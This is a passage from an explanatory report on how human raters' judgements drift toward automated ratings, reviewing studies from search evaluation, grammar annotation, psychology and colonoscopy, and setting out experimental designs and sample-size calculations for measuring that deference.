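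Simulations can miss the problem too. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports that, across about 3.7 million simulated tests, the corrected tests kept false alarms at the intended rate even with a biased and noisy judge. The simulations varied the judge's bias and noise, the type of data and the number of items and labels, but they did not vary influence on the human labels.

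Influence can also lead the retailer to plan for too few human ratings. In two-stage sampling, the number needed depends on R², which measures how well machine scores predict human scores. Suppose the retailer has machine scores for 2,000 answers and wants the precision that 200 human ratings alone would give. If R² is 0.5, it needs about 105 human ratings. But if the raters in its pilot study move their scores halfway toward the machine's, and blind human scores and machine scores have equal variance, R² will appear to be 0.85 and the retailer will plan for only about 32.

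The damage depends on how biased the machine is. If its errors cancel out, the average rating will still be right. But the retailer needs blind ratings to know that, and a machine can be right on average but wrong about particular groups of answers. *Beyond Hard Labels* (2026) cites earlier work showing that machine errors can distort estimates of how one variable relates to another. The same family of corrections is meant to prevent this. If the machine overrates refund answers by 0.10 and rates delivery answers correctly, raters who move halfway toward its scores will leave an error of 0.05 in the comparison between the two groups.

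### Search results with and without the machine's grades

Search evaluation provides a rare comparison of blind and influenced ratings in a working benchmark. The Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), which the US standards agency NIST runs each year, compares search systems by having trained assessors grade how relevant each retrieved passage is to a query. *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models* (Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues, 2024) tested several ways of grading results from 77 entries by 19 teams. The automated grades came from UMBRELA, a tool that used GPT-4o.

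In the fully manual method, assessors graded every passage without the machine. In the filtered method, the machine first removed the passages it graded irrelevant, about 40% of the total, and assessors graded the rest without seeing its grades. In the post-edited method, assessors saw the remaining passages grouped by the machine's grades, which they could change.

The researchers then ranked the entries twice, once by the human grades and once by the machine's. The table gives the rank correlations between the two rankings, where 1 means they are identical.

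| Human grading method | Queries | Correlation over all queries together | Average correlation within single queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully manual | 27 | 0.890 | 0.553 |
| Filtered, machine's grades hidden | 29 | 0.885 | 0.616 |
| Post-edited, machine's grades visible | 30 | 0.867 | 0.718 |

Within single queries, the human and machine rankings were most alike when assessors saw the machine's grades. The last two rows are especially useful to compare because both groups graded filtered passages, but only one saw the grades. However, each method covered different queries, and leaving out a third of the queries changed the averages by up to about 0.09 in either direction, so some of the gap may be due to chance.

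The overall system rankings were about equally close to the machine's whichever method people used. Averaging over about 30 queries removes much of the disagreement, and a shift that affects all systems equally doesn't change their order. Upadhyay and colleagues also found that rankings from the two assisted methods were no closer to the fully manual ranking than the machine's was. They concluded that adding people to the automated process had no obvious benefit, and that the machine could replace manual grading for comparing systems overall.

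In *LLM-based Relevance Assessment Still Can't Replace Human Relevance Assessment*, Clarke and Dietz (2024) object that the high correlation depends partly on weak entries that any method would place near the bottom. Among the 20 best entries, the correlation between human and machine rankings was only 0.51. A team that included Clarke had deliberately built an entry that ordered its results by a language model's relevance judgements. It came fifth in the machine ranking and 28th in the human one.

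In a simulation where every team used UMBRELA to reorder its results, the results improved by human grades, so teams would have good reason to do this. But by UMBRELA's grades, twelve systems now had a ranking score above 0.95, where 1 is perfect, while by human grades they scored 0.68–0.72. Only 27 queries had fully manual grades, so the exact ranks are uncertain, but a gap of more than 0.2 is hard to dismiss. The human assessors had not seen UMBRELA's grades. If they had, the measured gap would probably have been smaller.

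Human and automatic grades still differed widely in the next competition. *Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (2026) reports agreement of only 0.30–0.34 between the best automatic graders and human assessors. Assessors who post-edited such grades would have had to change many of them.

### When assisted labels are more correct

One defence of assisted rating is that labels may move towards the machine's because the machine is right. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), a related study of the 2024 competition, offers some evidence for this. Assessors judged whether cited passages gave full, partial or no support to the sentences that cited them. Their labels matched GPT-4o's 56% of the time when they worked from scratch and 72% when they edited its labels. By the formula above, that rise corresponds to copying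 on about 36% of items, if the two sets of queries were equally hard.

The researchers had another person judge 537 sentences on which an assessor and GPT-4o disagreed. This person sided with GPT-4o on 51% of the sentences from the unassisted condition and with the assessor on 31%. For the assisted condition, the figures were 52% and 37%. The assessors had sometimes missed support in the middle or at the end of a passage, so GPT-4o's labels could have corrected real mistakes.

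But the check covered only disagreements, so it could not catch wrong labels that an assessor had accepted. A second language model, Llama 3.1, agreed with GPT-4o even more strongly, but this evidence is weaker still because the two models may make the same mistakes.

An older experiment on grammar did check accepted labels, and its results favoured human work. In *Anchoring and Agreement in Syntactic Annotations*, Berzak, Huang and colleagues (2016) had five trained students mark the grammatical structure of 360 sentences. For each sentence, one student corrected another student's analysis, and two others corrected the output of two computer parsers, Turbo and RBG. The researchers assigned these jobs at random and didn't tell students whose work they were correcting. The table shows how often each parser correctly identified both the word that another word depended on and the relation between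 them, according to each set of labels.

| Source of the corrected labels | Turbo's accuracy | RBG's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A student | 82.3% | 82.1% |
| Turbo | 89.2% | 84.9% |
| RBG | 84.4% | 87.9% |

The two parsers scored equally well against labels that started from a student's work, but each scored clearly higher than the other against labels that started from its own output. Each parser's score also rose when the labels started from the other's output, because the two made some of the same mistakes. Using one system to suggest labels and testing a different one therefore reduces the inflation in scores but does not eliminate it.

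A fifth student ranked the labels wherever they differed, without knowing where they came from, and preferred those that began with a student 57–64% of the time, depending on the parser and the kind of label. When a student had approved an analysis that only one parser had produced, the preference for the human alternative was 74–85%, compared with 52–58% when both parsers had produced it. The result shows that careful annotators can approve output that their colleagues consider worse. It doesn't mean that human-made labels are still better, because these parsers were much weaker than today's models.

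Even if assisted labels are more accurate, they can be unsuitable for comparing machines. In the earlier example, the machine is right on 800 of 1,000 answers. Seeing its labels raises raters' accuracy from 80% to 90% on those answers but lowers it from 55% to 45% on the other 200. Suppose the retailer compares its current machine with a faultless one, once using the assisted labels and once using the unassisted ones.

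| Reference labels | Labels that are correct | Current machine's measured accuracy | Faultless machine's measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind | 75% | 73% | 75% |
| Made with the current machine's labels in view | 81% | 83% | 81% |

The assisted labels contain fewer mistakes, but more of those mistakes come from the current machine. The current machine is marked right for repeating them, and a machine that gives the correct answers is marked wrong, so the retailer would keep the worse machine. Soboroff's *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (2024) similarly argues that when labels come entirely from a language model, no system can score higher than that model. Human review has the same effect if it leaves enough of the model's mistakes in place.

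### Training the next automated rater

The retailer may also use its human labels to train a better automated rater. In *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*, Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn of a loop in which an automated rater's labels train search systems, whose output then trains the next automated rater. They expect small biases to grow with each round until the rater no longer reflects human judgement.

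Human review can slow or stop such a loop, depending on how much review there is. In the earlier example, a machine scores answers 10 points too high on a 100-point scale, and otherwise unbiased raters move halfway towards it, so their ratings are 5 points too high. A new machine that learns those ratings perfectly will also be 5 points too high, and after another round the error will be 2.5 points. Influenced ratings therefore slow the correction, but the error keeps shrinking as long as people review every training label and their own standards stay the same.

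The error shrinks far more slowly if people review only 5% of the labels and the machine's scores fill in the rest. The next machine would be 9.75 points too high. If each round of training also adds half a point of new error in the same direction, the error eventually settles at 1 point with full review but 20 points with 5% review. If reviewers rated that 5% without seeing the machine's scores, the final error would fall only to 10 points. A retailer that reviews few labels therefore needs to use them to correct the rest instead of just mixing them in.

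The mistakes that remain after review may also be harder to notice than those that raters remove. In the German study of pandemic tweets, Beck and colleagues found that students corrected many obvious errors, such as a tweet about a fashion model in a protective suit that the machine had labelled as a comment on pandemic measures. A plausible mistake is more likely to go uncorrected and be used to train the next machine.

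Testing the new machine on labels from the same process that produced its training ratings will not reveal the bias it learned from them. In the example with full review, the machine trained on ratings that are 5 points too high matches new ratings of the same kind perfectly, so its measured bias is zero. Dietz and colleagues recommend testing each generation on the same set of human labels, kept out of training, and treating a steady fall in agreement as a sign of collapse. This works only if people made those labels without seeing any machine's ratings.

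## Whether long exposure weakens raters' own judgement

Blind ratings are a sound standard only while the raters' judgement is sound, and months of working with a machine might change that judgement. Suppose the retailer's raters have seen the machine's scores for half a year and now approve more answers that give the wrong refund period. They may be trusting the score they see, repeating mistakes they learned from the machine, or losing the ability to spot such mistakes.

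### What happens when the display goes off

If raters are only trusting the displayed score, they regain their accuracy as soon as they stop seeing the score. If they do not, the kind of mistake they make gives a clue to the cause.

| Problem | Blind ratings just after the display goes off | New mistakes in those ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Over-reliance | As accurate as before the machine arrived | None |
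| Carried-over errors | Less accurate | The kind the machine made |
| Skill loss | Less accurate | Many kinds, including those the machine avoided |

Skill loss should appear first on problems that the machine caught reliably, because raters had stopped looking for them. Errors carried over from the machine appear where the machine was wrong, and they may fade quickly, whereas a lost skill returns only with practice. Low effort can look like skill loss, but a rater who has merely stopped trying should recover when given a good enough reason to try.

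### Errors that outlast the machine

In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, Vicente and Matute (2023) used an invented disease to test whether people carry over an AI's errors. Participants classified images of 2,500 dark and light cells by the more common colour. A simulated AI labelled 50 of 60 images correctly but was wrong on all ten with 40% dark and 60% light cells, which people working alone rarely got wrong.

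In the first experiment, with 169 psychology students, those who saw the AI's labels misclassified 2.2 of the ten images on average, compared with 0.7 for those without labels (a difference of 0.59 standard deviations). Two further experiments, with 199 and 197 online participants, removed the labels partway through. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, later repeated the test with 243 people, some of whom never saw labels. The table shows error rates on the kind of image the AI always got wrong.

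| Experiment | AI's labels visible | After the labels disappeared | People who had not seen the labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023, second | 35% | 18% | 5% |
| 2023, third | 37% | 33% | 7% |
| 2026, third (no warning) | 35% | 24% | 6% |

In the second experiment of 2023, the gap after the labels disappeared was about half a standard deviation. Formerly assisted participants made almost no errors on images with the opposite mix, 60% dark and 40% light, which the AI had labelled correctly. They seem to have learned the AI's rule, since a loss of skill or attention should have led them to misclassify more of those images too.

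They also applied that rule to new cases. When the two colours were equally common, so that no answer was right, formerly assisted participants answered in line with the AI's bias on an average of 2.9 of five images, compared with 2.2 for the others. In the third experiment, the figures were 3.7 and 2.7, even though 81% of participants in that experiment said they had noticed the AI making mistakes.

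The 2023 paper describes this as a long-term influence, but participants did the unaided part straight after the assisted part. The experiments therefore don't show whether the errors would last until the next day. Some participants may also have reasonably inferred that the AI's advice drew on information about the disease that the instructions had left out. A rater with a written refund policy has less reason to infer this about an automated rating.

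Warning people that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes may help. In a 2026 experiment with 198 people, such a warning roughly halved the error rate after the labels disappeared. In the experiment with 243 people, the rate was 15% with the warning and 24% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. The warning made almost no difference while the labels were visible (32% against 35%).

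For the retailer, carried-over errors mean that a blind hold-out may contain the machine's mistakes even though nobody saw its scores for those answers.

### First answers that drift

Raters can also adopt a machine's standards while they are still working with it. *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) reports experiments with 1,401 people. In one, participants saw a set of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more happy or more sad. Exactly half the sets were sadder, but the first 50 people chose "more sad" 53% of the time, and a neural network trained on their answers did so 65% of the time.

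Another 50 people then judged 300 sets. For each set, they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could revise their own. Their first answers were blind to the network's answer for that set, yet the share of "more sad" answers averaged 56%, up from 50% before they met the network (0.84 standard deviations). It reached 61% in the last block of trials. Other groups saw answers from people, or received false information about where the answers came from:

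| Source of the answers | What participants believed | "More sad", first block | "More sad", last block |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network | AI | 50.7% | 61.4% |
| Network | A person | 50.5% | 55.3% |
| People | AI | 49.0% | 54.6% |
| People | A person | No clear change | No clear change |

The network's stronger bias and its label as an AI both contributed to the drift. The locked first scores in a second-look pipeline could drift in the same way.

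The network exaggerated the human lean because the answers it learned from were noisy. If labels are nearly random, always guessing the more common one is the best strategy. When the researchers trained a network on random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it classified every set as "more sad". When the labels were accurate but had the same small lean, the network's lean stayed at 3 points. A retailer that trains an automated rater on inconsistent labels from slightly lenient people could therefore end up with a markedly more lenient rater, and its human raters may then learn that leniency.

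### Polish endoscopists before and after AI

Evidence from months of real work comes mainly from medicine. Sánchez's review of clinical reasoning found only one study with direct evidence of skill loss, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025). The study covers four Polish centres where doctors examine the bowel with a camera. In late 2021, the centres introduced an AI system that marks possible growths on the screen. After that, the date of an examination determined whether the system was on or off.

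The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before AI was introduced and the three months after. The same 19 doctors, with an average of almost 28 years' experience, did both sets. They found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 226 of 795 examinations before (28.4%) and 145 of 648 after (22.4%), a fall of 6.0 percentage points (95% interval 1.6 to 10.5). After adjustment for patients' age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were 0.69 times the earlier odds (0.53 to 0.89).

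The fall is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the comparison can't show that AI caused it, because other things changed in the same months. Poland suspended its bowel-cancer screening programme on 1 January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists. The number of examinations, including those with AI, rose from 795 to 1,382. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, suggests that the heavier workload could have lowered detection. Osmani also doubts that such experienced doctors could lose a skill in three months, and thinks they may have changed their habits instead.

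The researchers had no data on how long doctors spent inspecting the bowel, so they could not test whether doctors had rushed. They also had no comparison centres that went without AI over the same period, which would have helped to show how much detection fell for other reasons.

Three details of the results add to the doubt:

- Examinations with AI found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier 28.4%, although chance could explain that gap. Either the doctors lost more than the AI added, or something else lowered detection with and without AI.
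- The rate fell from 37.5% to 22.4% among the five female doctors, but only from 25.2% to 22.4% among the 14 men. The centre with the highest starting rate also had the largest fall. An unusually good spell before the AI arrived could explain part of both results.
- The number of advanced adenomas found per examination did not change, so there is no sign that doctors missed more of the most worrying growths.

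The doctors were also still using AI on other days, so they may have got used to waiting for its marks without losing the ability to search. In a published reply to letters about the study, Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori call their work hypothesis-generating and ask for trials to test whether the effect is real. Similarly, if the retailer's raters switch between assisted and blind work, a poor result on the blind hold-out could come from the switching rather than weaker judgement.

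### What happened after the AI was removed

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, tested whether the effects of working with AI last after doctors stop using it. Thirteen Norwegian doctors performed 5,013 colonoscopies in three stages: before AI, with AI and after its removal. The table shows how often they found at least one growth of 5 millimetres or more.

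| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 with up to 1,000 earlier colonoscopies | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 with more than 1,000 | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After adjustment for differences between patients, neither group's unaided detection had clearly changed. For the experienced doctors, the odds ratio was 0.93, with an interval of 0.76 to 1.12. With a starting rate of 28.3%, that interval ranges from a fall to about 23% to a rise to about 31%, so the Norwegian results don't rule out a loss almost as large as the Polish one.

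Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the Polish effect may be temporary, since the Polish doctors were still using AI on other days. Alternatively, the experienced Norwegians may have had little reason to rely on a system that did not help them find more growths. Among the less experienced doctors, ordinary learning could have hidden a loss, because the last stage came on average 17 months after the first. Three of the seven also did 25 or fewer examinations in that stage.

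A three-year Japanese study suggests that doctors can learn from working with AI. According to the *Author commentary on Taishi Okumura et al* (2026), it followed 53 doctors through 4,712 colonoscopies with and without AI. Those who started with high detection rates continued to improve in unaided examinations, while those with low rates did not clearly change. In *Reply to Henry and East* (2026), Okumura says that skills may have transferred from assisted work, but urges caution. Doctors can also improve over three years without AI.

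In *Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy reduces the detection*, Henry and East (2026) question whether overall detection is the right measure. In the Japanese study, doctors found invasive cancer in 1.8% of examinations without AI and 0.7% with it. Henry and East suggest that AI may draw attention to trivial growths and away from dangerous ones. Okumura replies that there were only 47 such cancers, most of them large enough to see without AI, so differences between the patients are a likelier explanation. The objection still matters for the choice of test, because a rater could get better at spotting the misspelt names that a machine underlines and worse at noticing a wrong refund period, while the total number of errors found stays the same.

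None of these studies followed professional raters, such as annotators or translation assessors, over months of work with a machine, so it is unknown whether such raters lose skill. Searching a moving image for small growths also differs from comparing a chatbot's answer with a policy, so the size of any effect in colonoscopy is weak evidence of its size in text rating.

### How a skill could fade

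The simplest mechanism is lack of practice. A rater who no longer looks up the refund policy will gradually forget its exceptions. In a letter that shares the Polish study's title, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) call this "skill reallocation", by which they mean that people practise less of what a tool does reliably and turn their attention elsewhere. They consider it harmful only if an organisation fails to preserve the skills it needs when the tool is missing or wrong. They recommend working regularly with the AI switched off and checking performance separately with and without it.

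Raters who see the machine's labels may also get less feedback on their mistakes. In the earlier example with 1,000 answers, a blind rater mislabels 250. The machine is right on 160 of those, so a disagreement could alert someone to the mistake. A rater who sees the machine's labels mislabels 190, but disagrees with the machine on only 80 of those. The share of mistakes that a disagreement can reveal falls from 64% to 42%. The rest are mistakes the rater shares with the machine, and repeating them uncorrected could make them habits.

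Raters' standards can shift without any loss of ability. A rater who has become used to a machine's inflated scores may still rank the answers correctly while scoring them all 5 points too high. The retailer can correct that with a few examples with agreed scores, but a rater who no longer notices wrong refund periods needs retraining.

New raters may never acquire the skill in the first place. A before-and-after study would find no decline in someone who has only ever corrected pre-filled labels, because they have no earlier unaided performance to compare with. In another letter on the Polish study, the gastroenterologists Levartovsky and Kopylov worry that trainees who learn with AI will wait for its marks and never develop an expert's way of searching. They propose regular training sessions without AI. The Norwegian trial doesn't settle this, because all its doctors had done at least 100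 colonoscopies before they took part.

### How a machine could teach

Good machine ratings can also improve raters' judgement. In another of Glickman and Sharot's experiments, 120 people estimated what percentage of dots on a screen were moving to the right. They gave each estimate before seeing an algorithm's answer. One algorithm was always correct, one was about 25 points too high, and one was accurate on average but erratic.

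With the correct algorithm, people's average error fell from 15.0 points to 13.5. It was 14.4 with the erratic one, so practice probably explains part of the gain. With the algorithm that guessed too high, people's own estimates rose by about 2 points. Both effects grew with exposure. In longer follow-ups with 50 people each, error fell by 3.6 points with the correct algorithm, and estimates rose by 5.0 points with the one that guessed too high.

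People had already committed to an estimate when they saw the algorithm's answer, so they could see how far off they were. A pre-filled form doesn't allow that comparison, so showing raters the automated rating after they have made their own is probably the better way to train them. The DeepMind raters who improved between waves may have learned partly in this way.

Raters who use a machine that is right about most answers but wrong about refund exceptions could learn both its correct judgements and its mistake, and they may not be able to tell which they have learned. The correct and the biased algorithm changed participants' estimates to about the same degree, but participants believed that the correct one had influenced them more. Asking raters whether the machine has changed their judgement is therefore a poor substitute for testing them without it.

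## Experiments that measure deference

To find out how much its raters defer to the machine, the retailer has to compare ratings made with and without the machine's rating on the screen. The quantity to estimate is

effect of the display = accuracy with the display − accuracy of blind ratings,

calculated once for the answers that the machine rates correctly and once for those it gets wrong. A negative effect on the second set is over-reliance.

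As the break-even calculation showed, overall accuracy can rise while raters miss more of the machine's mistakes. The published differences across the ten datasets that Berger and colleagues combined imply that AI advice raised people's accuracy by about 5.5 percentage points where the AI was right and lowered it by about 5.3 where it was wrong. Because the AI was right 77% of the time, overall accuracy rose by about 3 points. The same two effects would cancel out with an AI that was right 49% of the time, so an overall figure from one machine is weak evidence about another.

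The split can also change whether a display appears to help. In the used-car experiment, Mishra and colleagues found that written explanations raised the share of appropriate decisions by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on the rest of the display. People overruled wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Showing the judgements from photographs and specifications separately also raised the share of appropriate decisions, but it measurably reduced how often people overruled wrong advice.

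### Assigning raters or answers at random

In the simplest experiment, the retailer randomly assigns raters to two groups. One group sees the machine's scores on every answer, and the other rates the same answers blind. The comparison measures the effect of always seeing the scores, including any habits that raters form. It assumes that the groups don't share information and that the blind raters don't consult a chatbot of their own. The main drawback is that the experiment needs many raters, because chance can put the better raters in one group.

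Alternatively, the software can hide the score on a random half of each rater's answers. Each rater then works both with and without the score, so stable differences between raters cancel out. Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024), in *Does AI help humans make better decisions?*, analysed a trial of this kind in a Wisconsin court. For a random 948 of 1,891 arrested people, a judge saw a computer-generated risk assessment before deciding whether to require cash bail. The judge's decision matched the computer's recommendation in 75.5% of those cases and in 69.9% of the cases where the judge did not see the assessment. The difference of 5.6 percentage points had a standard error of 2.0, and the share of wrong decisions did not clearly change.

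Randomising answers works only if the scores that raters saw earlier don't affect how they rate now. Wang and Baiocchi (2026), in *Evaluating Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making Over Repeated Algorithm Exposure*, reviewed 274 randomised trials of algorithmic assistance and found that only 51 dealt with changes in behaviour over repeated use. They prove that randomising answers gives a biased estimate if each further exposure pushes results in the same direction.

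In one of their models, people follow the machine more often when they have seen its advice on more of their recent cases. Suppose the retailer's raters agree with the machine 5 percentage points more often when they first see its score, and 15 points more often once they are used to seeing it on every answer. In a trial that hides half the scores, raters get only halfway used to the display, so the trial would measure a rise of about 10 points and underestimate deference in normal work.

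Wang and Baiocchi call the 5 points the immediate effect and the other 10 the habituation effect. To separate them, the retailer can introduce the display to different raters at different times. It can then compare raters who first see the scores in week three with colleagues who have always seen them and colleagues who never have. The full design also removes the display for some raters, which helps detect skill loss. This design needs more raters, so when few are available, Wang and Baiocchi suggest considering the simple comparison between raters who always see the scores and raters who never do.

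The retailer can also test for carry-over in its existing data. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) did so for the Wisconsin trial. If earlier displays had no influence, the share of cases with an assessment on one hearing date should not predict the judge's decisions on the next. The test compares the observed relationship with those found when a computer redraws the assignments at random. The test found no sign of carry-over, but it may have been too weak to detect any. More generally, *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (2025) argues that an experiment's design can itself induce cognitive biases in decision-makers, and so change the effect that researchers want to measure.

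### Rating both ways in turn

In a crossover experiment, each rater rates one batch of answers blind and another with the display. The retailer randomises the order and swaps the batches between raters, so that neither practice nor an easy batch favours one condition. The studies of pathologists and breast-screening readers did not randomise the order, and everyone worked alone first.

Carry-over is a problem here too. Suppose that, on answers the machine gets wrong, the display lowers accuracy by 10 points, practice raises it by 3 in the second batch, and people who have already used the display do 4 points worse when they return to blind rating.

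| Order | First batch | Second batch | Display minus blind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blind, then display | 55% | 48% | −7 points |
| Display, then blind | 45% | 54% | −9 points |

Averaging the two orders removes the effect of practice, but gives −8 instead of the true −10. This understates the harm from the display, because the display also worsened some of the blind ratings.

The order was random, so without carry-over the two groups should have the same combined score across both batches, but they have 103 and 99. The gap of 4 is an estimate of the carry-over. It is imprecise because it compares different people, and a small study can easily miss a real gap. The retailer can instead use only the first batches, which give the correct −10 from half the data. A break of several weeks between batches may also give the influence time to fade.

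### Planting errors

A good machine makes too few mistakes for any of these comparisons to work well on real errors alone. If it is right 98% of the time, a rater who checks 400 answers sees about eight mistakes. The retailer can add mistakes by having experts decide the correct label for some answers, then showing raters the wrong one. It measures how often raters still give the correct label and compares this with blind ratings of the same answers.

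The expert check has to come first. If the software reversed the machine's label on random answers, some of the planted errors would be correct labels, because reversing a wrong yes-or-no label makes it right. With a machine that is right 90% of the time, one planted error in ten would be correct.

The method depends on raters treating planted errors like real ones, so the errors should resemble the machine's usual mistakes, as they did in Beck and colleagues' study. It also depends on the extra errors not changing how hard raters look. People catch frequent errors more readily than rare ones, so a test in which half the labels are wrong will overstate how many errors raters would catch in ordinary work.

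Planting errors also has drawbacks. It can reduce trust. Zouhar and colleagues planted 12 errors per 100 segments, and translators accepted fewer of the machine's marks just after a planted error. Wrong labels can also end up in the real data, so the software has to tag every planted error, and someone has to rate those answers properly before the retailer uses them. In medicine, it is safer to plant errors in past cases than in live ones, because a doctor who accepts a planted error in a live case could harm a patient.

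Experimenters should tell raters beforehand that some of the automated ratings they see will be deliberately wrong. The warning may make raters more careful than usual, but secret tests would be unfair if the results affected their pay or jobs.

Researchers can avoid the deception by selecting mistakes the system really made. In *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023) had people judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake, with advice from a system that was right on 86% of reviews. Each participant saw 16 reviews, chosen so that the advice was wrong on eight, so the advice they saw was far less accurate than the system's usual advice.

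### Shifting scores at random

Planted errors show whether raters resist a clearly wrong rating. The retailer can measure how much ordinary ratings influence raters by randomly shifting the displayed scores, as in the earlier example, where a 10-point shift moved human scores by 4 points.

The method also works for labels. The software could show "accurate" on a random half of a set of doubtful answers and "inaccurate" on the rest. If raters choose "accurate" on 82% of the first half and 58% of the second, the displayed label determined 24% of the ratings, provided no rater deliberately does the opposite of what it suggests. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human-AI Complementarity* (2024) draws the same parallel with instrumental variables, which economists use to study influences that change some people's choices but not others'.

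This design can measure deference without known correct answers, but without them it can't show whether the deference did any harm. By raising some scores and lowering others, the retailer can check whether they influence raters equally in both directions. As with planted errors, raters should know beforehand that some of the displayed scores will be false.

### Comparing answers on either side of a threshold

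Some pipelines already contain a natural experiment like the one among the veterinary radiologists, where a red triangle appeared only at 60% confidence or above. If the retailer's software shows the machine's verdict only when its confidence is at least 70%, a sudden change in ratings between answers at 69% and 71% is probably an effect of the verdict. The retailer can fit a curve to the ratings on each side of the threshold and measure the gap between the curves at that point. Comparing average ratings above and below the threshold would be less reliable, because answers with higher confidence differ in other ways too.

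The radiologists who saw the AI's output from the start could see its numerical confidence on both sides of the threshold. Fogliato and colleagues therefore measured only the effect of the red triangle in that group, not that of the whole display.

The comparison assumes that nothing else changes at the threshold. If the software also sends answers below 70% to senior raters, the retailer can't separate the effect of the verdict from that of seniority. The result applies only to answers near the threshold, so it may not hold for the machine's high-confidence mistakes. The method's great advantage is that the retailer can use existing logs without deceiving anyone or changing anyone's work. But the logs must be large. If 4% of answers fall close enough to the threshold, 10,000 ratings provide only 400 useful ones.

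### Worse judgement or more reluctance

When raters who see the machine's ratings catch fewer of its errors, they may have become worse at recognising errors, or they may be just as good at it but hesitate to contradict the machine. Signal detection theory distinguishes between these explanations.

A hit means that the rater's label differs from a wrong machine label. A false alarm means that it differs from a right one. The measures are

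sensitivity: d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

criterion: c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

where z converts a percentage into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 20% becomes −0.84. Higher sensitivity means that raters are better at telling wrong labels from right ones. A higher criterion means that they need more evidence before they contradict the machine.

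| | Hits | False alarms | Sensitivity | Criterion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blind raters | 80% | 20% | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Display A | 60% | 8% | 1.7 | 0.6 |
| Display B | 60% | 20% | 1.1 | 0.3 |

With either display, raters miss 40% of the machine's errors instead of 20%. With display A, they can tell right labels from wrong ones about as well as before and are only more reluctant to overrule the machine. If the machine is right 90% of the time, their overall accuracy rises from 80% to about 89%. Paying them more for each error caught might lead them to catch as many errors as before, but they would also raise more false alarms. With display B, raters are worse at telling right labels from wrong ones, so encouraging them to overrule the machine more often would not solve the problem. They may need better evidence or more time.

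Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, found a shift only in the criterion, meaning how much evidence people needed before saying yes. They randomly assigned people to five versions of a word puzzle, and 290 participants remained after exclusions. Participants judged whether a set of 16 words contained a given theme. The simulated advice was right 70% of the time. Neither accuracy nor sensitivity differed clearly between the versions, but people who received recommendations needed less evidence to say that a theme was present than people working alone did. Those who could explore the evidence without a recommendation showed no clear shift.

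The signal people had to detect in that experiment was a theme in the puzzle, so the results don't show whether they became worse at catching the machine's mistakes. Each person also completed only ten puzzles in the test phase, so estimates of individual sensitivity are rough.

Small numbers cause a further problem when a rater catches every planted error, because z(100%) is infinite. A common correction, used in *Weighing votes in human-machine collaboration for hazard recognition* (2022), replaces a rate of 1 with (n − 0.5)/n and a rate of 0 with 0.5/n, where n is the number of trials. A perfect rater then gets a corrected hit rate of 90% with five planted errors and 97.5% with 20. If the false-alarm rate stays the same, the second test gives a sensitivity about 0.7 higher just because it is longer. The retailer should therefore give every rater the same number of planted errors, or estimate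 sensitivity for the whole group at once.

### How many errors and raters

Suppose that blind raters catch 70% of planted errors, and the retailer wants to detect a fall to 60% among those who see the display. With the usual 5% significance level and an 80% chance of detecting a real fall of that size, each group must rate

n = [1.96 × √(2 × 0.65 × 0.35) + 0.84 × √(0.70 × 0.30 + 0.60 × 0.40)]² / 0.10² ≈ 356

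planted errors, where 0.65 is the average of the two catch rates. Detecting a fall of 5 points instead of 10 would take almost four times as many.

The formula treats every rating as independent, but a careful rater catches more errors throughout. Twenty ratings from one person therefore provide less information than one rating each from 20 people. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in ratings that comes from stable differences between raters. If each rater gets m planted errors, the retailer must multiply the total by the design effect, 1 + (m − 1) × ICC. With an ICC of 0.05, the requirements are:

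| Planted errors per rater | Design effect | Planted errors rated per group | Raters per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.45 | 517 | 52 |
| 20 | 1.95 | 695 | 35 |
| 40 | 2.95 | 1,051 | 27 |

If planted errors make up 5% of the work, a rater has to rate 400 answers to see 20 of them. Two groups of 35 raters would produce 28,000 ratings. This is a large experiment for a retailer with 1,000 answers, but a modest one for a pipeline that handles 50,000 records a day.

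A crossover design could need far fewer people, because each rater serves as their own comparison. On the same figures, about 17 raters would be enough if each rated 20 planted errors blind and another 20 with the display. This assumes no carry-over and that the display affects everyone equally.

Before their experiment, Beck and colleagues estimated a design effect of 1.25 from earlier labels and calculated that they needed at least 2,750 people. Specialist studies can rarely recruit that many. Fogliato and colleagues estimated that theirs had only about a 60% chance of detecting a 1-point difference in agreement with the AI.

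Recruiting more raters doesn't make up for using too few different errors. In the emissions experiment, only four wrong suggestions counted towards the results, and catch rates depended heavily on the type of error. If every rater sees the same 20 mistakes, the retailer learns only how people handle those 20. Giving each rater a different selection from a larger set of errors makes the result more likely to hold for the machine's future mistakes.

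### Deciding which answers are right

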